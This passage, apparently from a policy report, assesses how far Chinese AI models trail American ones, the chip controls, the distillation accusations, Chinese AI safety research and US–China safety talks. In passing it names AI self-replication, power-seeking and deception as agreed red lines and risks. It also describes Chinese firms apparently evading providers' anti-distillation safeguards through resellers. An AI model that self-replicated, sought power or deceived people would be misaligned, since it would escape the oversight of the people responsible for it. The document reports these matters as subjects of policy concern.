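The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 on January 20, 2025, did more than any other event to discredit the essay. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and anyone could download it.

Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy has also funded, combines scores on many standard tests into one index. R1 scored 139. OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a version updated two months before R1's release, scored 130, and o3-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released 11 days after R1, scored 141. Grok 3, released that February by Elon Musk's company xAI, scored about the same as R1, but Epoch AI estimates that training it took almost 90 times as much computing power.

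That comparison makes DeepSeek look a little better than it should. Epoch AI is less certain of its figure for Grok 3, and a model that reasons at length costs more to run. But R1 shows that a company with far fewer chips could be months behind, and on some tests hardly behind at all. It also weakens one of Ding's reasons for expecting a lag. In 2023 he had found no Chinese paper on training a language model with human ratings, and he suspected that the technique required know-how that outsiders couldn't get from American papers. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by a related method, rewarding correct answers, and described it openly.

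DeepSeek did not show that computing power had stopped mattering. American companies soon moved ahead again, and by December 2025 no Chinese model had outscored OpenAI's o3, released that April.

### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI measures the gap as the time since the best American model was no better than the current best Chinese one. A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out and 11 months after the *Foreign Affairs* essay. By this measure, Toner, Xiao and Ding were right that the gap was more than a year, but their informants expected Chinese companies to take about twice as long to close it as they did.

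The US government has its own estimate. Its AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats models like students taking the same exam. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI calculates the scores that best fit all the results, on a scale where 200 more points roughly triples the odds of success. CAISI (2026), an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored it at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time.

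V4 was only about two months behind on DeepSeek's own tests but eight months behind on CAISI's. The choice of tests accounts for most of the difference. V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests, but on a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so the private tests are better evidence. CAISI has an interest in the result, because its duties include advancing American leadership in AI. But it chose its tests before seeing the scores, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly.

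In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It ranked third on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that officials in Washington had until then taken comfort in a lead of six to twelve months. Ryan Fedasiuk, who had led CSET's study of Chinese military contracts and was now at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

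A week after the launch, British and American government testers found a larger gap in hacking ability. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a second test of 41 tasks, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in about 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the British institute's broader estimate of how far open models trail.

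| Period | Source | Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Early 2025 | UK institute, in The Decoder | Open models and the frontier | 6 to 10 months |
| January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | 8 months |
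| April 2026 | DeepSeek's tests, as CAISI read them | The same | 2 months |
| Mid-2026 | UK institute, in The Decoder | Open models and the frontier | 4 to 7 months |

Comparisons of open and closed models are a fair guide to the gap between China and the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

Other estimates use percentages. Bloomberg's analysts found that Chinese models trailed US models by 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent in October. These percentages are hard to interpret because, when the best models get most of the questions right, a few points can separate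 two models that differ a great deal on harder work.

Measuring the lag in months has a different flaw. Under Epoch AI's method, the gap grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops. Headlines written in the week of a big Chinese release therefore make the gap look smaller than it usually is. All of these estimates leave out models that companies haven't released.

In late 2026, Chinese models seem to be four to nine months behind American ones overall, and further behind in hacking. That gap is much smaller than the essay's two or three years, though American companies have released stronger models since K3.

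### Chips, censorship and delay

Toner, Xiao and Ding were mostly right that a chip shortage would hold Chinese companies back, though they overestimated how much. They had pointed out in 2023 that Chinese researchers could legally rent the best American chips from cloud providers. That stayed possible for more than three years. On November 19, 2026, a US Commerce Department rule began requiring licenses for large amounts of computing in data centers abroad.

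The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes the early effects, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and may not release it until 2027. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, a quarter of that size, and claimed that a new design made it as good as models three or four times bigger.

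That fits a pattern of Chinese developers making up for scarce chips with efficiency. Analysts in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cited efficiency as one reason the gap had narrowed. It is unclear whether efficiency can also make up for the loss of rented chips. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expected a gap of up to nine months. In the newsletter article *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) forecast that the American lead would grow from between three and six months to nine months. Both forecasts were made within days of the rule, so they are weak evidence that the slowdown has happened.

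The censorship argument has proved the least accurate. Government rules did delay Chinese companies, and the first eight approved chatbots didn't reach the public until August 2023. But MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* later counted 117 approved models. Ding correctly expected officials to soften the draft rules. He also thought censorship might push companies away from public chatbots and toward business software, but public chatbots spread quickly.

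### Distillation and dependence on American models

The remaining claim, that Chinese developers depended on American work, has become the most disputed. Toner, Xiao and Ding meant that they depended on published research. Since 2024 the dispute has been about distillation, in which a developer puts difficult questions to a stronger "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the good answers.

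In one such public project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in November 2024 how they took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples with the help of another OpenAI model, and used them to improve an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports this and other cases from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. This practice, called distillation, is common everywhere and isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

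American accusations of distillation began with DeepSeek. In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people thought to be connected with the company extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI, and when R1 came out David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, according to Just Security. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, and the White House did the same in April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued then that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at blocking the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations* reported that the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter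 with other governments. China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed charge, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens (fragments of words) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly hid their requests by spreading them over many providers and using gray-market resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement".

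That last claim is probably too strong. Developers first train a large model on trillions of tokens of text, so answers numbering in the billions can't have supplied most of what these models contain. Epoch AI's figures also show that DeepSeek did a great deal of its own training. Distilled answers could still matter a lot at the end of training, when a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model to reason or write code. One American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people who knew the Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

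Better evidence is arriving now that American companies are blocking distillation. One person familiar with Z.ai said that these safeguards contributed to the delay of GLM-5.5. If Chinese releases keep slowing while their developers still have chips, the agencies were closer to the truth. But the chip rule arrived in the same month as the reports of delay, so its effects will be hard to separate from those of the safeguards.

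If the accusations are broadly right, Chinese developers still depend on American work, as the essay argued, though in a new form, and they follow much more closely than Toner, Xiao and Ding expected. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong seemed to agree about the risk, and warned that relying on distillation could leave Chinese developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### Regulation with a shorter lead

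The case for regulation relied on American companies having a long lead and on Chinese companies slowing down if American ones did. With a two-year lead, the Chinese response hardly mattered, because a law that delayed American companies by six months would still have left them 18 months ahead.

With a seven-month lead, American companies slowed by six months under a new law would be one month ahead if their Chinese competitors kept up their pace, but still seven months ahead if those competitors could only follow. The evidence on distillation suggests something in between. The delay also depends on what the law requires. The audits and transparency rules that the essay proposed might slow American companies by much less than six months, and a rule that delayed the public release of American models would also delay anyone hoping to distill them.

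Toner, Xiao and Ding's conclusion could still be right, but the confident estimate that made it easy to accept was wrong. They did concede that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner". A senator who remembered only "years, not months" would have been badly surprised by DeepSeek, and might reasonably have trusted the next reassuring estimate less.

Ding's 2024 book is about diffusion, so a Chinese model as good as the best American one would not refute it.

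## Research on Chinese AI safety debates and its use in US–China talks

Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that Congress could regulate AI because Chinese companies were too far behind to take advantage. As the gap narrowed, another argument for restraint became more important. If influential people in China also fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, the two governments might agree on precautions so that neither has to slow down alone. In 2018 Ding had called it a myth that hardly anyone in China discusses AI ethics and safety. Since 2023, the most detailed evidence in English has come from Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance.

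### Concordia AI's reports

Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, used to be an investment banker. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a conference biography, also lists him as a policy affiliate at GovAI. He gave Concordia's first report on Chinese AI safety to other participants at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

The second edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), tried to measure Chinese research on the dangers of advanced AI. Concordia collected papers released between April 2023 and May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It kept only work on the safety of large models or of AI used for science, and excluded military AI. The monthly average rose from six papers in the first seven months to nearly 15 in the last six.

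That makes a total of about 130 papers, compared with 460,000 Chinese AI papers from 2019 to 2024 in CSET's database. The rise is probably real, but safety research was growing in other countries too, and Concordia had no American count to compare it with. The most common subject was alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend. Few papers tried to explain what happens inside a large model.

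Concordia also looked for serious research groups by searching for people who were among the last two or three authors on at least three of the papers. Authors in those positions have usually directed the work. It found 11 groups, mostly at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. Eight had a leader who had won or been nominated for a top conference's best-paper award, or who was among the most-cited 2 percent of scientists in the field. These honors reflect past work on other subjects more than the safety research. "Chinese" is a loose label here, since one of the 11 groups belongs to Microsoft and ByteDance's researchers did their safety work in the United States.

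The rest of the report rests on laws, standards, speeches, company documents and polls, and many of its findings are unflattering:

- China's leaders were promoting faster AI development and stronger safety at the same time, with no apparent focus on the most advanced systems.
- A new national standard for generative AI named deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons as long-term risks, but set no tests for them.
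- The National Natural Science Foundation's first call for research on aligning large models with human values offered 3 million yuan (about $400,000), and only two of its six topics concerned safety.
- DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model described no tests against any safety benchmark.

Zhou, Ng and Tse could cite statements to the contrary. In late 2023, Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed Xi Jinping on AI in 2018, warned that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". He was writing for newspapers run by the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department. An engineer working for a committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, also called loss of control over AI a possible threat to humanity's existence.

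Donors' money is harder to trace here than at CSET. Concordia says that no government or political group funds it, and it discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It lists no foundation in that disclosure, so Tse's post at GovAI is the clearest link to the circle that Open Philanthropy supported. Concordia also advises the safety committee of an industry alliance that four Chinese government departments oversee. These ties give it access that a Washington think tank can't get, but also a reason to be tactful about the people it describes.

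Concordia's tact doesn't seem to have harmed its work. It now runs its own safety tests on advanced models, and in 2026 it reported, in headlines in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against losing control had stagnated and that its risk scores had risen severalfold. It announced a new edition of the full report in the newsletter that July.

### Other readings of the Chinese debate

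Concordia also translates articles by Chinese experts. So does Ding, who in ChinAI published a 2025 report on AI safety and security by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. AI Safety in China summarized what is almost certainly the same report. The report says that people might lose control of AGI, but that this is a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely to happen soon. This is probably closer to the typical official's view than Gao's articles are. A collection of translated warnings about AI includes only writers who give such warnings, so it can show that some prominent Chinese experts are worried, but not how many are.

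A June 2025 study from the Carnegie Endowment examined the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leading Chinese laboratories and universities launched the association in February 2025 at an international summit in Paris, and described it as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Carnegie saw it as a sign that Chinese experts had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks while the government was still pushing AI into the economy. Unlike the British institute, which is part of the government, the association is a network of existing centers. Its official address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

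Matt Sheehan, Carnegie's specialist on Chinese AI policy, has tried to change the question that officials ask. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an article he wrote with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president, which says that officials in Washington often ask them who is winning the AI race. They answered that "artificial intelligence is winning" and that neither the United States nor China is ready for it.

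Hannas and Chang's team at CSET read similar Chinese sources for a different purpose. Their January 2025 study of Chinese critiques of large language models drew on government announcements and on the public statements and research of leading scientists. The scientists complained that language models were expensive and unreliable and reasoned poorly, and several preferred designs inspired by the brain. The study also described state-sponsored research on giving AI "values", partly for safety and partly so that it would serve the needs of the state. A reader at Concordia might have seen the scientists' complaints as common ground with Western safety researchers, but Hannas and Chang took them as a warning that the United States was relying too heavily on one approach. They recommended funding others and watching Chinese research more closely.

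### Unofficial meetings

Diplomats call talks between private experts "Track 2", and talks that officials join unofficially "Track 1.5". Zhou, Ng and Tse counted eight such dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to the spring of 2024. Only two focused on the safety of advanced AI, out of more than 40 US–China dialogues on all subjects. Most participants were foreign policy or military experts, and few were scientists or company representatives.

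The best known of the exceptions is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading Western AI scientists, convened it with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. The group met in October 2023 and again in Beijing in March 2024, where it agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without human approval
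- seeking power
- helping people to build weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks
- deceiving people

The group also wanted governments and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research money on safety and governance. Signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu AI.

Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024 of red lines that AI must not cross, two months before the Beijing meeting, so the scientists cannot be credited with bringing the term into Chinese policy. The statement shows that senior Chinese figures were willing to sign alongside Western scientists. It is unknown whether the statement changed anything that Zhipu AI did.

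These meetings can also make agreement look broader than it is. Toner, who visited Shanghai for a conference in 2025, told ChinaTalk that people in the AI safety community often ask her why the two governments aren't discussing how to avoid a race to superintelligence. She said the governments haven't agreed on what the problem is, or on what either country's interests are. At one discussion she attended, even the Chinese organizers disagreed about whether to talk only about superintelligence or to include broader questions of development.

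ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports a survey on how much such disagreement matters. Specialists in US–China relations and participants in Track 2 dialogues rated possible topics for official talks by their value and by the chance of progress. Both groups thought most topics valuable, but the specialists gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic. They may know something the specialists don't, but people who doubt that talking helps are also less likely to join a dialogue.

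### The official record

The governments have held fewer meetings than the experts, and most of the results are recent.

| Date | Occasion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2024 | First official talks on AI, in Geneva | An exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Peru | Both affirm that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Late 2025 | Trump and Xi meet around the APEC summit | Xi mentions cooperation on AI, but the American side doesn't |
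| May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing | Agreement to hold official talks on AI |
| September 20, 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent meets Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York | Proposal for alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security |
| September 25, 2026 | Xi visits the White House | A permanent dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | By Bessent's account, agreement on human involvement in military decisions that use AI |

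According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Americans went into the Geneva talks wanting to know whether China would control the dangers of AI by the same standards as the United States, while most Chinese experts cared more about their country's right to develop AI and how far American export controls would go. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, praised the talks in its headline and quoted experts who accused the United States of undermining cooperation.

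The nuclear statement is the only firm result from the Biden years. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended seeking such a statement in 2021. It was probably easy to agree to, since neither government is likely to want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. The statement still allows AI in the warning systems and networks that inform the decision. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua, has argued that banning AI from those systems is unrealistic and that the two governments should work out detailed red lines for its use there.

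The governments then stopped discussing AI risks formally for two years. After Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the trip's three most important achievements and said they might begin within four to eight weeks. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* noted that China had not confirmed that schedule. The New York talks, the first with a public result, took place 18 weeks after the visit.

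By then both sides had said roughly what they wanted. Bessent's first aim was to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. In May, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, had proposed a "race to the top" on safety. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and listed narrower measures, including exchanges on how to test models and a way to communicate about AI incidents. She feared that one country might mistake a malfunction in another's AI system for a deliberate attack.

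Both measures became part of the official agenda within six months. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a November 10 speech in which Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. No public evidence shows that Bessent's team had read Xiao, Concordia or the scientists' joint statements, and governments have used hotlines since the Cold War. The research probably mattered more as preparation, since by 2026 both countries had experts who knew each other and had lists of modest proposals ready.

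The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term. The difference is mostly branding, but an American who read only the White House version could think that the two countries were negotiating over machines smarter than people.

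The day before the Shenzhen summit opened, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, and the public statements did not explain what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that mistrust is only part of the problem, and that an agreement between leaders creates "a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize a response.

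In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which covers far more than nuclear weapons (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But "involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to pressing a button when the software recommends it. Danzig had warned in 2018 that keeping humans in the loop would help little.

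New American rules on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad took effect the day Trump spoke. Analysts told CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), that the rules would test the improvement in relations. Paul Triolo, one of the first American analysts of the 2017 plan, has argued that portraying Chinese progress as the result of theft and loopholes will make technical talks on safety harder, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. So far the governments have kept talking despite the restrictions, and Bessent announced the military agreement a day after the rules took effect.

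### Propaganda, power and the meaning of safety

In spring 2026, at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Critics accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Doug Kelly, who runs an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centers and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", but within weeks he was promoting his own talks with China.

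Kelly's charge has a more serious version. A country that is behind in AI has an obvious interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down. Chinese officials also like to present their government as the responsible power, and they can do so in speeches without China giving anything up. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 against unrestrained competition in AI.

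Chinese leaders' statements to their own officials are better evidence. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The official study guide to the decision, which Xi helped to edit, treated AI as a matter of public safety and national security, alongside biological threats and natural disasters. In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng, a co-author of Concordia's report, called this one of the strongest public signs of concern at the top of the Chinese system. Gao's warnings also appeared in newspapers for Party officials. Neither the guide nor these warnings make much sense as propaganda for Americans.

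Skeptics also say that the scientists who worry most have little power, and they have a good case. China's science minister wrote in a magazine overseen by the internet regulator that "development is the greatest security". The budget for alignment research was small, and a think tank close to the industry ministry gave loss of control a fairly low priority. This objection is hard to reconcile with the charge of propaganda, because a scientist can't easily be both a mouthpiece for the state and someone it ignores. Most of the people at these meetings are somewhere in between, since they advise officials, who sometimes listen.

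Washington also affects how much influence Chinese advocates of AI safety have. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

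The last objection is that *anquan*, the word for both safety and security, in practice also covers political control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined a national standard that requires developers to guard against 31 main risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity and social stability, are at the top of the list. Companies must refresh their test questions at least once a month. An American who hears, correctly, that China tests every public chatbot for safety might not realize that much of the testing is about politics.

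Ng accepts that Chinese rules have mostly dealt with social stability and data security, but argues that the same system could serve other purposes. Developers already have to register their models and assess them for safety, so regulators who became worried about biological weapons could add that risk to the assessment. Her argument is plausible, but Chinese regulators have been slow to act on it. AI Safety in China reported that the final versions of the first national AI security standards, released in 2025, still dealt with current harms. In September 2026 Concordia's newsletter reported that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, and that a standards committee had issued a third version of its framework for managing AI's dangers.

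## The dispute over whether this research inflated or tempered the sense of a race

The American and Chinese governments now hold talks on AI safety, but many people in Washington still describe AI as a contest with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" People who think this belief is dangerous disagree about who spread it. Critics on the left blame the effective altruist network around CSET, while its defenders say CSET corrected exaggerations about China. Others blame technology companies. Some conservatives accuse effective altruists of wanting China to win.

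### The charge against CSET's network

Jacob Davis has argued since 2023 that effective altruists stoked hostility toward China over AI. His February 2024 article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, describes an "open-door policy" at the Biden White House for effective altruist think tanks. Davis thinks they used this access to present AI as a new arms race. His main evidence is the chip export controls. People at CSET had written about holding back Chinese AI, and some of them then took White House jobs that let them do it.

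In *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, Davis (2025) argued that the policy had also failed. Ben Buchanan had described AI as a "triad" of data, algorithms and computing power, and he and his colleagues had chosen to concentrate on computing power. Davis thought DeepSeek, a Chinese company short of chips, had shown that this was a mistake by succeeding with better algorithms. Investors who had also bet on computing power lost money when Nvidia's shares fell from $144 to $118 in late January 2025. The officials lost nothing, and Davis saw no way for markets or voters to hold them to account.

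Former officials have confirmed Davis's claim that CSET alumni were central to the controls, and it is fair to worry about such a large policy coming from such a small group. But he goes too far in suggesting that CSET directed the controls, which needed Jake Sullivan's backing and went well beyond CSET's published advice. DeepSeek also trained its models on American-designed chips. Davis expected the network to keep its power "come what may", but Trump's officials soon closed the White House office where several of its members had worked, and later loosened the chip rules.

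Davis's evidence is mostly about how the United States should respond to China. It doesn't show that CSET made officials think Chinese AI was stronger than it was. If anything, he accuses the network of underestimating Chinese companies.

Paul Triolo, who had analyzed the 2017 plan when it came out, makes a related case in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review. He traces the controls to "compute governance", the idea that governments can manage dangerous AI by controlling the chips it needs. Researchers first discussed this as a way to stop anyone from misusing AI, and he thinks the focus narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. He calls CSET an early driver of both the attention to China and the idea that the United States could use choke points to slow China down.

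Triolo's history is probably the better guide to how concern about AI accidents turned into policy against China. His account of the consequences is less reliable. He expected the American approach to prevent progress on international AI safety, but the American and Chinese governments opened a permanent dialogue in 2026 with controls still in place. He also wrote that the leading Chinese AI companies have little or no connection to the military. CSET has since found military units asking for systems built on DeepSeek's models, although a unit can use an open-weight model without the company's help.

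Some CSET alumni do talk as if they are in a race. In Senate testimony in December, Chhabra (2025) said the Chinese Communist Party was seeking "run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies and supply chains. He had left the White House for Anthropic by then, so his testimony is weak evidence of what CSET taught officials in 2019.

### The defense, and the split over chips

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had heard from Toner and Ding in 2019, recommended that Congress start a crash program to build AGI. Some effective altruists then debated online whether their own movement had helped bring about the recommendation.

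CSET's defenders remembered it as opposing escalation. In their account, its early research showed that China was less advanced than Washington believed, and effective altruists supported the work because they thought false fears made an arms race more likely. The 2019 estimate of Chinese spending fits this description well. *Mainframes*, CSET's 2020 study of news coverage, also said that the arms race narrative "obscures more than it reveals" and could lead governments to neglect safety.

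CSET's work still helps people who make this argument. In April 2026 Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese industrial policy, told the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that China "is pursuing a different approach to AI", and cited CSET's translation of the AI+ policy in his testimony.

The defenders were less sure about the chip controls. One argument for them is that, unlike a crash program, they slow China without speeding up American AI. Other effective altruists replied that the controls were the clearest example of hawkishness, because their purpose was to beat China. Sullivan's call for "as large of a lead as possible" supports their view of officials' aims. Slowing a rival does differ from speeding up, but the Chinese government has little reason to care about the difference.

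People who favor an American lead in AI also say that it makes agreements easier. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States and China could set up a safety protocol only because the United States was ahead. He was defending his own government's policy, and nobody can know whether China would have talked if the two countries had been level.

Some of the disagreement is about probabilities. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI may oppose a race even if there is only a 5 percent chance that advanced AI is hard to control. Someone who thinks a world dominated by China's AI would be about as bad will compare that 5 percent with the chance that China develops advanced AI first. Both judgments depend on how much racing would change each risk. The research on Chinese strength matters because a weak China gives people less reason to accept the added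 danger of a race.

There is also some hearsay that effective altruists who worked on policy in Washington were more hawkish than the rest of the movement. The explanation given for this is plausible. Analysts who say that AI will be enormously powerful but that beating China isn't urgent may find few listeners in Washington, which gives them an incentive to adopt a more hawkish view. If this happened, the donors' money could have increased talk of a race even though the donors wanted less.

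### The conservative charge

In *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative advocacy group, argues that effective altruists are helping China. He compares them to people who wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He says their donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on think tanks and policy fellows, and that a fellow they funded was behind Senator Richard Blumenthal's proposal to license AI developers. He thinks such rules would burden American companies while Chinese companies kept going.

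Erwin could have made a stronger case by citing the 2023 essay by Toner, Xiao and Ding, which supported regulation with an estimate of China's lag in AI that proved much too long.

Davis and Erwin each describe a different part of what the donors' grantees did. A mistaken estimate isn't evidence of wanting China to win, and Erwin doesn't mention the chip controls. People from the same network did more to restrict Chinese AI than to regulate American AI, since the controls became law and Blumenthal's licensing plan did not.

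### Companies and investors

In a May 2026 article in Transformer, Yi-Ling Liu gave technology companies and investors most of the blame for the idea of a race. The article is based on a paper Liu wrote with three others, including Transformer's editor and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also funds the center where Liu works. The article discloses both connections and names CSET and RAND among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, though a reader could still suspect it of shifting blame away from the think tanks the donors fund.

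Technology companies were warning about Chinese competition by 2017, when Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

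The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, tracked how this argument spread. In 2021 an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued in a paper that antitrust bills in Congress threatened national security. Twelve former senior defense officials then made a similar case in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to the large technology companies. When the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence closed in October 2021, Eric Schmidt set up the private Special Competitive Studies Project under the same leaders.

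Defense companies had a financial interest in the idea of a race. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. CSET had estimated in a 2019 memo that the two governments spent about the same on AI research. Wang may have been counting something else, but his claim shows that a careful memo could do little to counter a more memorable figure.

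By 2024, competition with China was a standard argument against AI regulation. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, set up a website with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 advice on the White House's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in the advice from Anthropic and Google.

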